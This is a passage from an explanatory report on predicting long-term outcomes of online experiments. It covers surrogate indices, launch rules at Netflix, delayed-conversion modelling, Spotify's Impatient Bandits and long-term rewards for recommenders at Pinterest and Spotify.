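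slope = Σ(effect on clicks in half A × effect on retention in half B) / Σ(effect on clicks in half A × effect on clicks in half B)

The sums run over experiments, with each effect measured as a deviation from its average. On average, the numerator now reflects only the true covariance, and the denominator reflects only the true variance.

Economists would describe this as an instrumental variables problem. An instrument is something that shifts the surrogate and is related to the outcome only through that shift, and random assignment in a past experiment is a natural candidate. The standard method, two-stage least squares, predicts each person's surrogate from their group and then relates the outcome to that prediction. But the prediction is just the group's average, so the method again fits a line through the noisy averages. Bibaut and colleagues (2023) avoid this by predicting each person's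 surrogate from other members of the same group, which is a form of experiment splitting.

All three remedies deal with noise, and none guarantees that the surrogates capture the whole effect. If changes also affect retention in ways that bypass the surrogates, subtraction still gives the right slope as long as the size of that extra effect is unrelated to the effect on the surrogates across experiments. The index then predicts only the part of the long-run effect that passes through the surrogates.

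*Many Hands Make Light Work*, a study done with the delivery company DoorDash, predicts a change's effect on day 55 from its daily effects on days 6 to 19. For each new experiment, it picks the past experiments whose early effects followed the most similar course and fits a regression to those alone. In data from 196 experiments, treatment effects followed a different trend over time from the outcomes themselves, contrary to what surrogacy and comparability together imply in a linear model. The method also predicted later experiments more accurately than methods that learn from average outcomes in each group. However, its theory assumes experiments so large that sampling noise is negligible. The measured effects on day 55 also come from the same users as the early effects, so shared noise may make the method look more accurate than it is.

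### When the shared noise is informative

A platform may only need to pick the best surrogate from a list, not to know the size of a long-run effect. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, argues that removing the shared noise can make this choice worse.

His example has two candidates. Candidate A's true effects have a covariance of 1.0 with the true effects on the main metric, and candidate B's have a covariance of 0.8, so A is better. A is also more closely related to the main metric across customers, so the shared noise adds 1.0 to its score and 0.4 to B's. Without a correction, the scores are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. A perfect correction restores the true values but shrinks the gap to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having a limited number of experiments stays the same. To rank the two as reliably as before, the analyst would have to cut that uncertainty to a quarter, which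 takes sixteen times as many experiments.

The argument depends on whether metrics that are correlated across customers also respond together to changes. Provenzano, of the online retailer Zalando, tested this with 69 candidate metrics and 262 experiments. He used experiment splitting to rank the candidates by how well the effects on each one tracked the effects on the main metric, then compared this ranking with one based only on the shared noise. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

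He then simulated archives of 262 experiments with similar properties, in which the correct ranking was known, and counted how often each method put two candidates in the right order. He repeated the simulation without shared noise.

| Treatment of the shared noise | Pairs in the right order | Same, with no shared noise in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with a correction only for noise in the candidate's own variance | 85% | 81% |
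| Kept, with no correction | 82% | 60% |
| Removed, ranking by slope | 73% | 72% |
| Removed, ranking by covariance relative to the candidate's spread | 64% | 63% |

The uncorrected ranking loses its lead when the data contain no shared noise, confirming that the noise was helping it. On real experiments that Provenzano had held out, methods that kept the noise again tended to do better, but no single difference was statistically significant.

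Much depends on how unusual this archive is. Only about 10 percent of the variation in measured effects on the main metric came from true effects, and that share was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A few experiments also dominated the results, so for a typical candidate the 262 experiments carried as much information as about ten equally influential ones. In the simulations, when true effects made up 60 percent of the variation, 262 experiments were enough for removing the noise and ranking by slope to beat the uncorrected ranking. At 10 percent, even 1,000 experiments were too few. The main metric was profit during the test and the following four weeks, which barely counts as a long-run outcome. Most of the 69 candidates were combinations of the same 14 metrics, and among those 14 alone, the correlation was 0.50 and could have been due to chance.

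The finding is therefore not a reason to leave the noise in when predicting the size of a long-run effect. It also does not help in the clickbait case, where people who click more stay longer but changes that raise clicks drive people away, so the shared noise biases the choice towards the wrong metric. A platform can use experiment splitting to find out which situation it is in.

### Fourteen days against 63 at Netflix

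Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) at Netflix also tested whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* covers 1,098 versions of personalisation algorithms from those tests. Their index, a refined autosurrogate, predicted a user's average daily outcome over 63 days from the same outcome on each of the first 14 days. They learned the weights either from the users' behaviour before the test or from a similar test.

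The two approaches led to the same statistical conclusion (a significant gain, a significant loss or neither) about 95 percent of the time. If Netflix launched every version with a significant gain, 79 percent of the versions launched using the index would also have been launched using 63 days of data (the precision). The index would have identified 65 percent of the versions with a significant gain after 63 days (the recall). No version that would have been launched using the index was significantly harmful in the 63-day data.

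Faster tests may be worth using even if they miss a third of the good versions. A team that finds 65 percent of the good versions needs about 53 percent more tests to collect the same gains, but shortening each test from two months to two weeks makes room for up to four times as many. This assumes that the team has enough good ideas to fill the extra tests and that running them costs little.

About 79 percent of the 63-day results were not significant in either direction, so a rule that called every result insignificant would have agreed 79 percent of the time. This makes the 95 percent agreement less impressive than it sounds, and precision and recall are better measures of the index.

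The comparison also favours the index because the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average:

63-day effect = (14 × average effect in days 1–14 + 49 × average effect in days 15–63) / 63

Suppose a new algorithm raises viewing by 10 minutes a day for two weeks, then lowers it by 2 minutes a day after that. Its 63-day effect is (140 − 98)/63, a gain of about 0.7 minutes a day. The 14-day and 63-day results both favour a launch, although the lasting effect is a loss. The 63-day average would turn negative only if the later daily loss were more than two-sevenths of the early daily gain. Shared noise also increases the agreement, since a chance surplus of keen viewers raises both measurements. A stricter test would compare the first 14 days with days 50 to 63 alone, and use different users for each.

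### Testing the launch rule

Platforms usually turn test results into decisions with a fixed rule, such as launching the version with the largest significant gain in a chosen metric. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) judge such a rule by how much it would have added to the main business metric if Netflix had used it in all past tests.

Adding up the measured gains of the winners exaggerates this total. Some versions win because of lucky noise, and the same noise also raises their main metric. If a hundred changes all had no effect, a rule that launches those with a rise in clicks would select groups that happen to contain more heavy users. These groups would also show better retention, so the rule would appear to improve it. Chou and colleagues therefore divide each test's users into several parts, choose the winner using all parts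 but one, and measure its gain in the part left out.

They applied this to 123 Netflix tests and compared the existing rule with two alternatives based on a new surrogate. The simple calculation put one alternative far ahead of the other, but the corrected one showed them about equal. Netflix adopted the rule of launching the version with the highest gain in the new surrogate, as long as either the old or the new surrogate shows a significant gain. Chou and colleagues estimate that this rule would have raised the total gain by about 33 percent. The evidence was suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, but the new rule was easy to adopt.

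Sometimes the main metric is available during the test and is merely too noisy to rely on. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out how much weight to give it and how much to give a more sensitive surrogate. For reasonably large tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to

[Λ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/m]⁻¹ Γ

Λ, Ω and m are as before. Γ lists the covariance between each metric's true effects and the main metric's true effects, and z is the number of standard errors a result must exceed for a launch. The term with Ω penalises noisy metrics. As the test grows, this term shrinks toward zero and the weight shifts entirely to the main metric.

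In 15 Netflix tests with 50 versions, the main metric was plays and the surrogate was clicks. About 60 percent of versions had a significant effect on clicks, and 25 percent had one on plays. The best weighted blend of the two metrics used only clicks below about 2 million users per group, put 48 percent of the weight on plays at 5 million, and put about 90 percent on plays at 25 million. According to the model, the blend beat either metric alone at every test size in the data.

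Chou's simulations also show that when teams rely on a surrogate alone, larger tests can lead to more mistaken launches. A change with no effect on plays may still have a small real effect on clicks, and a larger test is more likely to detect that effect. Blending corrects for this only when the test can measure the main outcome, so it doesn't help a team whose main metric arrives a year later.

### How effects change over time

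Some published evidence supports the workshop experts' view that effects rarely change sign. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Microsoft report that found no experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. Google also found that early effects usually have the right sign.

The size of an effect is much less stable. When Pinterest tested notification badges, daily users rose by 7 percent at first, but the gain later fell to 2.5 percent. In the Pandora experiment, effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. Participants from social media companies estimated that a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its long-term effect on daily active users.

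This helps to explain why the experts found simple autosurrogates hard to beat. They mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision as the long-run result, and a surrogate can pass that test even if it badly misestimates the size of the effect. In the Californian job-training trial, the autosurrogate estimate after six quarters was nearly twice the true effect, but it still gave the correct answer on whether the programme raised employment. Deciding whether a programme justifies its cost also requires knowing the size of the effect. The experts also valued simplicity because managers who can't find out why a complicated index moved soon stop trusting it.

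Most of the known reversals involve quality. In the Facebook ranking experiment described earlier, activity rose at first and later fell below that of other users. Removing the terms against clickbait and against pages built mainly to show advertisements had the largest impact. YouTube did the opposite, lowering the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it exceeded that of a group without the change. When Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them, they spent less time on the site at first but more than the control group after a year.

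An experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing suggests how this happens. Bing deliberately gave some users worse results. These users put more effort into refining their searches to complete the same task, so a simple count of searches would have shown higher engagement. But they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. People need time to learn that a service has become better or worse, so early engagement data can make a worse service appear successful.

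### Which experiments run long

The reassuring evidence comes from experiments that teams allowed to continue, which are not a random sample. Teams usually stop ordinary experiments early if the effects are very large in either direction, and they are especially quick to stop those that look harmful. Past experiments therefore provide more evidence about early gains than about early losses. Long-run holdouts, in which a random group goes without a change for months or years, are expensive to maintain, so platforms tend to reserve them for their most important changes.

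This selection could hide the reversals that matter. A team that judged YouTube's demotion of trashy videos after three weeks would have seen watch time fall and might well have dropped the idea, in which case the later gain would never have entered the archive. The archive therefore seldom shows that a bad start would have turned good, although it can show a good start turning bad if the team keeps measuring.

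Facebook's measurements showed higher activity after one month but lower activity after two years, so a study that ended after 63 days, like Netflix's, could easily have missed the reversal. Microsoft's standard, which requires a significant result in both directions, can also miss a real but small reversal when the long-run metric is noisy. The absence of reversals in such data shows that large, quick ones are rare among ordinary product changes, but it provides little evidence about slow reversals or about changes unlike those in the archive.

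Most of these studies also measure success by activity, watch time, retention or revenue. A surrogate that predicts watch time after two months has not been tested on whether viewers were glad they spent the time.

The workshop's participants agreed that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. Even one or a few long experiments can show whether an index predicts badly, although learning a new index takes many. At least seven platforms already run some experiments on single features for three months or more. To make the results representative, a platform could choose at random which experiments to extend, including some with disappointing early results. It should also keep the treatment fixed. Many long-run holdouts compare users who receive no changes with users who receive more and more of them over time, so the result measures the combined effect of all the changes.

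### Choosing a surrogate

An autosurrogate is a sensible default when the outcome is a frequent activity, the change resembles earlier ones and the decision depends mainly on the direction of the effect. It is less suitable for rare purchases, new products or changes that trade user activity against revenue.

When no early version of the outcome is informative and the platform has few long experiments, an observational index may be the best option. Two organisations at the workshop reported that effects on such an index were highly correlated with long-term effects in their experiments. The index may therefore help separate good changes from bad ones even if it misjudges their size. However, platforms often have too few long experiments to detect when it fails.

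An experimental index is preferable once a platform has many long experiments of the same kind, clearly more than the number of surrogates in the index. The analyst should remove the shared noise when estimating the weights, and check the index on experiments not used to estimate them.

The laptop store from earlier wants to know whether buyers still use their laptops after a year. Almost everyone still uses a new laptop after two weeks, so the autosurrogate barely varies. If the store has run only three year-long tests of its assistant, it also has too little data to learn reliable weights from them. It could use the index of complaints and days of use for routine changes, while keeping a random group of shoppers on the old assistant for a year. The store should wait for the year's results before relying on the index to judge a change that makes the assistant sound more confident, because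 that change affects the quality of advice, and early signals have misled platforms about quality before.

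## Choosing actions while outcomes are still pending

An advertising system picks an ad for every visitor, but most of the purchases that would show whether its recent choices were good have not happened yet. Unlike a team running a single experiment, it can't wait for the results before choosing the next ad.

Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown average payouts, picks one at each turn and sees only what that machine pays. Playing the machine with the best record so far earns money now, while trying the others (exploration) may reveal a better one. Regret is the average payout of the best machine minus that of the machine chosen.

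### What delay costs

If each payout takes 60 days to arrive, the player makes two months of choices before seeing a single result. Having more users doesn't shorten this period. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, analyse a platform that serves m users a day for T days, chooses among K options and learns nothing about a choice until d days later. Apart from a small rounding term, they prove that

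average regret ≤ (d/T) × √(2v log K) + 3σ × √(2K log K / (Tm))

Here v is the variance of the options' true average rewards, and σ is the spread of individual rewards around those averages. The second term shrinks as the number of daily users, m, grows. The first term does not depend on m, because a platform with ten times as many users still has no results on day 59. If an immediate signal predicted the reward perfectly, the first term would be zero.

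Delay is especially bad for a rule that always picks the option with the highest current score, because the scores don't change until results arrive and the rule keeps making the same choice. The first *Impatient Bandits* paper (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses Thompson sampling, which picks at random among the options that could plausibly be best.

### Counting "not yet" as "no"

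Purchases add a complication because a marketing system receives a delayed signal when someone buys but no signal when someone decides not to (Gigli and Stella, 2024). If three days pass after a click without a sale, the person may have decided not to buy or may still buy later.

Suppose a store credits an ad with any purchase made within 30 days of a click. Of every 1,000 people who click on its phone-case ad, 50 buy within three days and 60 within 30 days. For its laptop ad, the numbers are 30 and 100, because people take longer to decide on a laptop. If the store counts everyone who hasn't bought after three days as a non-buyer, it estimates purchase rates of 5 percent for the phone case and 3 percent for the laptop. It then shows the phone-case ad more often, although the laptop ad leads to more purchases per click. Collecting more three-day data doesn't correct the ranking and makes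 the store more confident in it.

*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes two older ways of handling late labels. One is to wait a long time for each label, but then the model learns from old data. The other is to record a "no" immediately and add a "yes" if a purchase arrives later, but this leaves the false "no" in the data.

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, instead added a second model that predicts how long purchases take. Write p for the chance that a person buys within the window, and F(t) for the share of eventual buyers who have bought by day t. Then

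chance that a silent person will still buy = p × (1 − F(t)) / (1 − p × F(t))

For the laptop, p is 0.10 and F(3) is 0.3, so someone silent after three days still has a 7.2 percent chance of buying. If 95 percent of buyers have bought by day 25, someone still silent then has about a 0.6 percent chance. Silence is therefore weak evidence of a "no" on day 3 but becomes strong evidence by day 25. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) applied Chapelle's framework to bandits.

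Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, start from a similar relation:

purchase rate within 3 days = purchase rate within 30 days × F(3)

Dividing the laptop's 3 percent by 0.3 gives the correct 10 percent, and dividing the phone case's 5 percent by its F(3), which is 5/6, gives 6 percent. The system can't estimate F from recent clicks alone, because few early purchases could mean either that few people will buy or that buyers take longer to decide. It has to learn the delays from purchases that arrive late.

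Delays estimated from each day's purchases can also be biased when traffic changes. Suppose half of all buyers buy on the day they click and the other half buy ten days later, and daily traffic has doubled in the past ten days. Today's purchases then include twice as many same-day buyers as ten-day buyers, so same-day buyers seem to make up two-thirds of all buyers instead of half. If 5 percent of clicks lead to a same-day purchase, a store using the two-thirds figure would estimate an eventual purchase rate of 7.5 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. Li and colleagues correct for this by weighting each past day by the number of purchases its clicks were expected to produce.

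Li and colleagues tested the method on 15.6 million ad clicks published by the advertising company Criteo. They compared it with a model that treated the lack of an early response as a "no" and an unrealistic one trained on the 30-day outcomes before they would have been available. Their method closed about 90 percent of the gap in prediction error between the two, compared with 24 percent for Chapelle's method. They then ran an eight-day A/B test on a tenth of the traffic in the advertising system of Kwai, a short-video app, and waited until every user's 30 days had passed before computing the results. Purchases and other target actions rose by 2.1 percent and revenue by 1.9 percent compared with the old system, which already corrected for delay in a different way.

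Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, split the waiting period into shorter windows and predict each one separately. In the laptop example, 3 percent of people buy in days 1 to 3, 4.1 percent of the rest buy in days 4 to 10, and 3.2 percent of those remaining buy in days 11 to 30. The overall rate is

1 − (1 − 0.03) × (1 − 0.041) × (1 − 0.032) ≈ 0.10

The prediction for the first three days can be trained on last week's clicks, and only the prediction for the last window needs clicks that are a month old. A non-purchase enters the training data once its window has closed, but a purchase enters as soon as it happens. This biases the estimates upward, because a recent buyer is counted while an equally recent non-buyer isn't. Keeping both out of the training data until the window closes would remove the bias.

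Both methods assume that buyers take as long to purchase as they did in the past. If a flash sale leads laptop buyers to order sooner, the three-day rate might rise from 3 to 5 percent without any extra sales over 30 days. Dividing by the old three-day share of 0.3 would then give an estimated 30-day rate of nearly 17 percent instead of 10 percent.

### Predicting which podcasts listeners will return to

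Many long-run outcomes build up gradually, unlike a purchase, which is a single event. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people keep listening to, and it measures this by the number of days on which a listener returns to a show in the 59 days after first playing it. This number varies widely between shows. Across 400 shows, the median was 3.4 days, with a quarter of shows below 2.6 and a quarter above 4.6. For a new show, the first complete results arrive two months after release.

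Each day, Spotify can see whether the listener came back, which is part of the final result. Impatient Bandits uses these daily signals to maintain a belief about every show, made up of a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty. It first learns from past shows the average pattern of returns over the 59 days, how shows differ from that pattern, and how listeners to the same show differ from one another. From these patterns it calculates how strongly returns in the first week, for example, predict returns in the second month. It then updates its belief about a new show each day with a Bayesian filter, which combines earlier beliefs with new evidence according to how reliable each is.

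The full version tracks all the days at once, but a single early signal is enough to show the calculation. Suppose past shows averaged 3.5 return days in total, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between shows. In the first week alone they averaged 1.0 return days, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the correlation between a show's first-week average and its final average was 0.8. The covariance is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.48. Individual listeners' first-week counts vary around their show's average with a standard deviation of 1.5. If n listeners to a new show average 1.4 return days in the first week, the updated estimate is

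3.5 + [0.48 / (0.4² + 1.5²/n)] × (1.4 − 1.0)

With 100 listeners, the estimate rises to 4.55 days and the standard deviation of the belief falls from 1.5 to 0.99. With 10 listeners, the first-week average is less reliable, so the estimate rises only to 4.0 and the standard deviation falls only to 1.29. Even millions of listeners could not reduce the standard deviation below 0.9 until data from later weeks arrived, because shows with identical first weeks still differ afterward.

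Thompson sampling turns these beliefs into recommendations. For each user, the algorithm draws a random value from its belief about each show and recommends the show with the highest draw. Between the show with 100 listeners and the one with 10, it recommends the lesser-known show about 37 percent of the time despite its lower estimate, which brings in the listeners needed to find out how good that show is. As the beliefs narrow, the algorithm recommends the weaker show less often.

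### The value of progressive feedback

Zhang and colleagues also measure how much the partial signals are worth. They compare the uncertainty about a show's average reward using only listeners whose 59 days are over with the uncertainty after adding everyone else's partial records. In their model, the value of progressive feedback is

VoPF = log(standard deviation without partial records / standard deviation with them)

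VoPF is zero if the early days provide no information, and the upper bound on regret is multiplied by exp(−VoPF). In the example, if the 100 listeners were the platform's only users so far, VoPF would be log(1.5/0.99), or about 0.41, and the bound would be a third lower before any listener had finished the 59 days. The definition assumes that every earlier user had tried the show, so VoPF depends on the signals and not on the algorithm. A company can estimate it from old data before building anything.

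McDonald and colleagues found that, given many listeners, eight days of Spotify data explain half of the variation between shows' long-run averages, and a month explains 95 percent. They then used recorded listening histories to simulate 180 days of recommendations from 200 shows, comparing Impatient Bandits with two other algorithms. One waited for complete results, and the other judged shows only by whether listeners returned the next day. The next-day algorithm did about as well as Impatient Bandits for the first month, but then it settled on mediocre shows and stopped improving. The algorithm that waited did badly for the first two months. Impatient Bandits performed closer to a hypothetical algorithm that receives all 59 days of data immediately than to either alternative.

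The algorithm depended on the history of past shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the starting beliefs learned from that history with generic ones, it did about as badly as the algorithm that waited for the outcomes.

### The live test at Spotify

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users, on a home-page shelf of podcasts that the user had never played. Both groups saw shows ranked by the same kind of score:

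score = chance that the user tries the show × expected active days in the 60 days after trying it

The control version estimated active days only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a default value. The new version used the Bayesian filter, so it could learn from last week's listeners.

| Change from control, per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows |
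|---|---|---|
| Users trying the show | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Active days over 60 days | more than +50% | +7% |
| Minutes listened over 60 days | more than +50% | more than +10% |

The new version got these results by recommending fewer new shows that listeners soon dropped and more that they returned to. The total number of new-show recommendations rose by only about 2 percent, too little to explain the results. Spotify later used the method for podcast recommendations to all users.

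The test supports the filter but not the exploration, because the tested version ranked shows by their estimated value and never tried an uncertain show to learn about it. Exploration was not a priority for the team running the test. The control system waited for complete results, so the test did not compare the filter with short proxies. The evidence against short proxies in this setting comes from the simulations and from earlier work at Spotify.

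### Discounts at the Boston Globe

A newspaper that discounts some subscriptions to increase revenue over several years must wait that long to see whether it chose the right subscribers. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used a surrogate index to avoid this wait at the *Boston Globe*. They predicted each subscriber's three-year revenue from six months of payments and reading habits, then looked for the subscribers whose predicted revenue a discount would raise.

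As with launch decisions on platforms, the index has to rank the best option first but need not estimate the size of the effect correctly. An error costs money only if it changes which offer ranks first, and the cost is then the true difference in value between that offer and the best one.

The first experiment, in August 2018, covered about 45,000 digital subscribers, of whom 806 were chosen at random to pay $4.99 a week instead of $6.93 for eight weeks. Subscribers who seemed likely to cancel had a higher chance of being chosen, and the analysis corrected for this. The resulting policy would give the discount to 21 percent of subscribers. Yang and colleagues estimate that it would raise three-year revenue by $40 per subscriber compared with no discounts (95 percent confidence interval $10 to $75).

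The second experiment, in July 2019, covered 95,000 subscribers and six offers, including a gift card and a thank-you email. Yang and colleagues kept exploring by recomputing the first policy on many random resamples of the data and setting each subscriber's chance of an offer to the share of resamples that favoured making one. The best policy learned from this experiment sent about a quarter of subscribers the thank-you email alone and gave about half a small discount, with an estimated gain of $30 per subscriber ($12 to $50). The combined gains are projected to be between $4 million and $5 million over three years, but the projection relies on the same kind of index used to choose the policies.

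Once 18 months of revenue data from the first experiment had come in, Yang and colleagues could run a firmer check. They relearned the policies to maximize 18-month revenue and scored them on what subscribers had actually paid.

| Basis for choosing who gets a discount | Result in actual 18-month revenue |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the first one to six months | No detectable gain over giving no discounts |
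| Index using one month of data | No detectable gain over giving no discounts |
| Index using two to six months of data | Significant gain over giving no discounts |
| Index using six months, compared with actual 18-month revenue | $8 less per subscriber (95% interval: $24 less to $5 more) |

Short-term revenue is a poor guide because a discount's cost comes before most of its benefit. Eight weeks at the lower price cost the newspaper about $15.50 per subscriber, while a subscriber who stays because of the discount makes up that loss over many later months. The index includes predicted revenue from those months. One month of data is too little even for the index, since no subscriber has yet reacted to the return of the full price.

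The last comparison in the table is weak evidence that the index is as good as the real outcome. Yang and colleagues scored the policies on a fifth of the subscribers, only about 160 of whom had received the discount. The two policies also agreed on 72 percent of subscribers, so the estimated difference rests on the remaining 28 percent. The interval for that difference includes both no loss and a loss of $24 per subscriber, which would be large next to an estimated three-year gain of $40. Yang and colleagues caution that the similarity may reflect statistical uncertainty. The possible loss has to be weighed against the year that the newspaper saves by acting after six months instead of 18.

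### When to wait and when to act

Waiting is better when the options stay the same for a long time, the early signals reveal little, and a year of imperfect choices does less harm than a lasting mistake. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) measured how much waiting reveals in Criteo's click data. Twelve hours after a click, the record contained about 45 percent of the information needed to know whether a purchase would follow, and after 30 days it contained nearly all of it. Longer waits always improved predictions, but the test used a fixed archive, in which old clicks don't become outdated.

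Waiting can fail completely when the options keep changing. In one of Spotify's simulations, the platform offered 60 shows and replaced the oldest one every day, so each show disappeared at about the time its first complete results arrived. The algorithm that waited for complete results never caught up, and Impatient Bandits had less than half its regret. In such cases it makes sense to use partial signals, provided there are past options of the same kind to learn from. The link between early and late results may also differ between groups of users. *DMRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this in advertising, where a predictor trained on all users together is least reliable for small groups.

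Late outcomes should replace predictions as soon as they are complete. The Bayesian filter does this automatically for each listener, but it uses past shows to estimate how early returns predict later ones, and someone has to redo that estimate when habits change. For purchases, outcomes for everyone who clicked in the same week should replace the predictions at the same time, after the window has closed. Otherwise buyers' results enter the data before non-buyers' results.

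When a system drops an option by mistake, late outcomes seldom correct the error, as with experiments that teams stop early. For example, the system may drop a podcast that looks poor in its first week but would draw people back when a new season starts. Random exploration protects against this, but it makes some recommendations worse.

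## Training a recommender for long-term value

Impatient Bandits measures a podcast's value by counting the days on which listeners return to it. Most platforms have a broader goal, such as keeping a user active for the next two months. That outcome is measured for each user over the whole period, but a recommender, the system that decides what each user sees, chooses individual items. A user might see 3,000 recommendations in two months and still be active at the end. If they all get equal credit, the recommender can't learn which ones helped.

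The long-term effect of one recommendation is hard to measure by showing different items to random groups, because the effect is tiny and people's habits vary enormously. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, liken the task to measuring what a single unhealthy meal does to lifetime health. Their other tests had shown that two ways of choosing one podcast recommendation at Spotify differed in long-term results. Yet even with 2.56 million recommendations, they could not distinguish the two by users' total podcast listening over the next 60 days.

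It is also unclear which recommendation deserves the credit. A listener may discover a show through a banner, forget it, and return to it after a reminder on the home page. The banner was valuable only because the reminder followed, and different teams may run banners and reminders.

### Two shows to rank

Platforms have dealt with this problem in three ways. Some reward an early behaviour, such as saving an item, that tends to precede long-term use. Others predict each item's long-term value and rank by that prediction. A third group applies reinforcement learning to whole sessions, with a reward that depends on how soon the user comes back.

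Suppose an audio app has to decide which of two shows to put first:

| | Show A | Show B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who play it when they see it | 10% | 6% |
| Players who then follow it | 5% | 30% |
| Later days on which a player returns to it | 1 | 4 |

An app that ranks by plays puts A first.

### Rewarding early behaviour

In an early example from Google, *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied 2 million people who seldom visited a large content platform. Five months later, only 2.3 percent had become frequent visitors. A model using behaviour from the first four weeks gave future frequent visitors a higher score than the others in about 69 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two of the best predictors were how soon people returned to the home page and how widely their viewing ranged across topics.

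The researchers then built these behaviours into the reward for each item a user consumed. One version was

reward = original reward × exp(5 × change in topic diversity)

An item that raised the diversity score by 0.1 therefore received about 1.65 times its usual reward. Another version multiplied the reward by 11 if the user returned to the home page within a set time and spent a long time on something there. Both versions increased visits in live tests.

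*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins. The researchers looked at users who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, and recorded what each did on one particular day. A model then predicted who would be active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. About 4 percent were. The model was about as accurate as Google's.

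At first, clicking on Pins and dabbling in many categories both looked like good signs that someone would become a regular user. But when the researchers counted actions per Pin seen and compared the result with each user's own recent average, both behaviours were associated with a lower chance of becoming one. Saving Pins and exploring from one Pin to related ones remained good signs.

Pinterest turned these findings into three rewards, which it computes from logs of what the user does after seeing a Pin. The reward for deeper sessions is

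R = w(a₁) + γ × w(a₂) + γ² × w(a₃) + …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the user's next actions, w is the value of an action such as a save or download, and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and the only valuable action is a save worth 1 at the third step, the original Pin's reward is 0.81. The second reward is a penalty for quick exits, in which the user opens a Pin, closes it almost at once and does nothing valuable afterwards. The third reward is 1 if the user engages with a Pin unlike any of their known interests, and 0 otherwise.

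For the first two rewards, the ranking model predicts what each Pin will earn and adds the predictions to those for immediate actions:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Each p is a prediction and each w is a weight, which is negative for quick exits. For new interests, Pinterest instead doubles the weight of the relevant training examples.

The audio app could treat following a show as its early signal and score each show by its chance of a play plus w times its chance of a follow. Of the users who see each show, 0.5 percent follow A and 1.8 percent follow B. With w = 2, A scores 0.110 and B 0.096, so A stays first. With w = 4, the scores are 0.120 and 0.132, and B moves ahead. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of w. Pinterest automatically searches for weights that improve retention metrics while leaving immediate engagement about the same.

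Live tests on Pinterest's home feed ran for three to four weeks, each with 1.5 percent of traffic:

| Reward | Successful sessions | Time in the app | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.36% | +0.10% | Weekly active users +0.1% |
| Penalty for quick exits | +0.16% | +0.35% | Fewer Pins hidden or reported |
| New interests | +0.1% | +0.15% | Share of weekly users with two or more interests +0.18% |

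A session is successful if the user takes at least one action such as searching, saving a Pin or opening one. The deeper-session reward also helped in other parts of the app, including notifications, where it raised weekly active users by about 0.11 percent.

The penalty for quick exits worked only on the second attempt. The first version counted any exit within one second, and early home-feed results improved overall. Longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging less and returning less often. The change had also drawn activity away from other parts of the app. Less active users decided faster whether a Pin was worth their time, so the second version lowered their threshold to half a second.

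Early behaviour is a convenient reward because it is plentiful, arrives quickly and works with almost any ranking model. After Pinterest reorganised its logs, getting a new reward idea into an experiment took about two days instead of three weeks. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) used return visits to saved items as the early signal and improved retention in an experiment with 24 million users.

The main weakness of this approach is that a behaviour can predict the goal without causing it. Pinterest found that people whose sessions lasted more than 20 minutes typically returned 2.7 hours sooner than people with shorter ones. But people who like Pinterest probably stay longer and return sooner anyway, so lengthening a session may not make anyone return sooner. Netflix (2024) describes the resulting failure in its own work, where a new model earns more of the proxy reward in tests on past data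 but leaves members less satisfied in live use. Netflix then adjusts the reward and tests again.

### Predicting returns to each show at Spotify

Spotify predicts the later value itself. Maystre and colleagues assume that recommendations help people mainly by starting habits with particular shows, so they count only later listening to the recommended show. This excludes most of the noise from the rest of a person's listening. The value of recommending a show today is then

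value = [P(play if recommended) − P(play if not)] × [1 + V(after playing) − V(after not playing)]

P is a probability, and V is the expected number of later days on which the user listens to the show. The first bracket is the recommendation's effect on today's listening, and the second is the expected number of listening days that a play today adds, including today.

Both subtractions matter for shows that the user already knows. Suppose a daily listener plays a show with probability 0.90 if the app recommends it and 0.88 otherwise, and that a play today raises expected later listening from 49 days to 50. Counting today, the recommendation adds 0.02 × 2, or 0.04 days. For a lapsed listener, the probabilities might be 0.20 and 0.05, and a play might raise later listening from 4 days to 12. The recommendation then adds 0.15 × 9, or 1.35 days, although the daily listener is far more likely to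 press play. Spotify's evidence for familiar shows comes only from past data.

For shows that are new to the user, the formula becomes much simpler. Spotify once selected shows for a random group of users but did not display the recommendations. These users were about ten times less likely to discover the selected show than users who saw the recommendation. Spotify therefore treats the chance of discovering a show unaided, and the later listening that would follow, as zero. This leaves the same kind of score as in the live test of Impatient Bandits:

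score = P(play) × (1 + expected return days)

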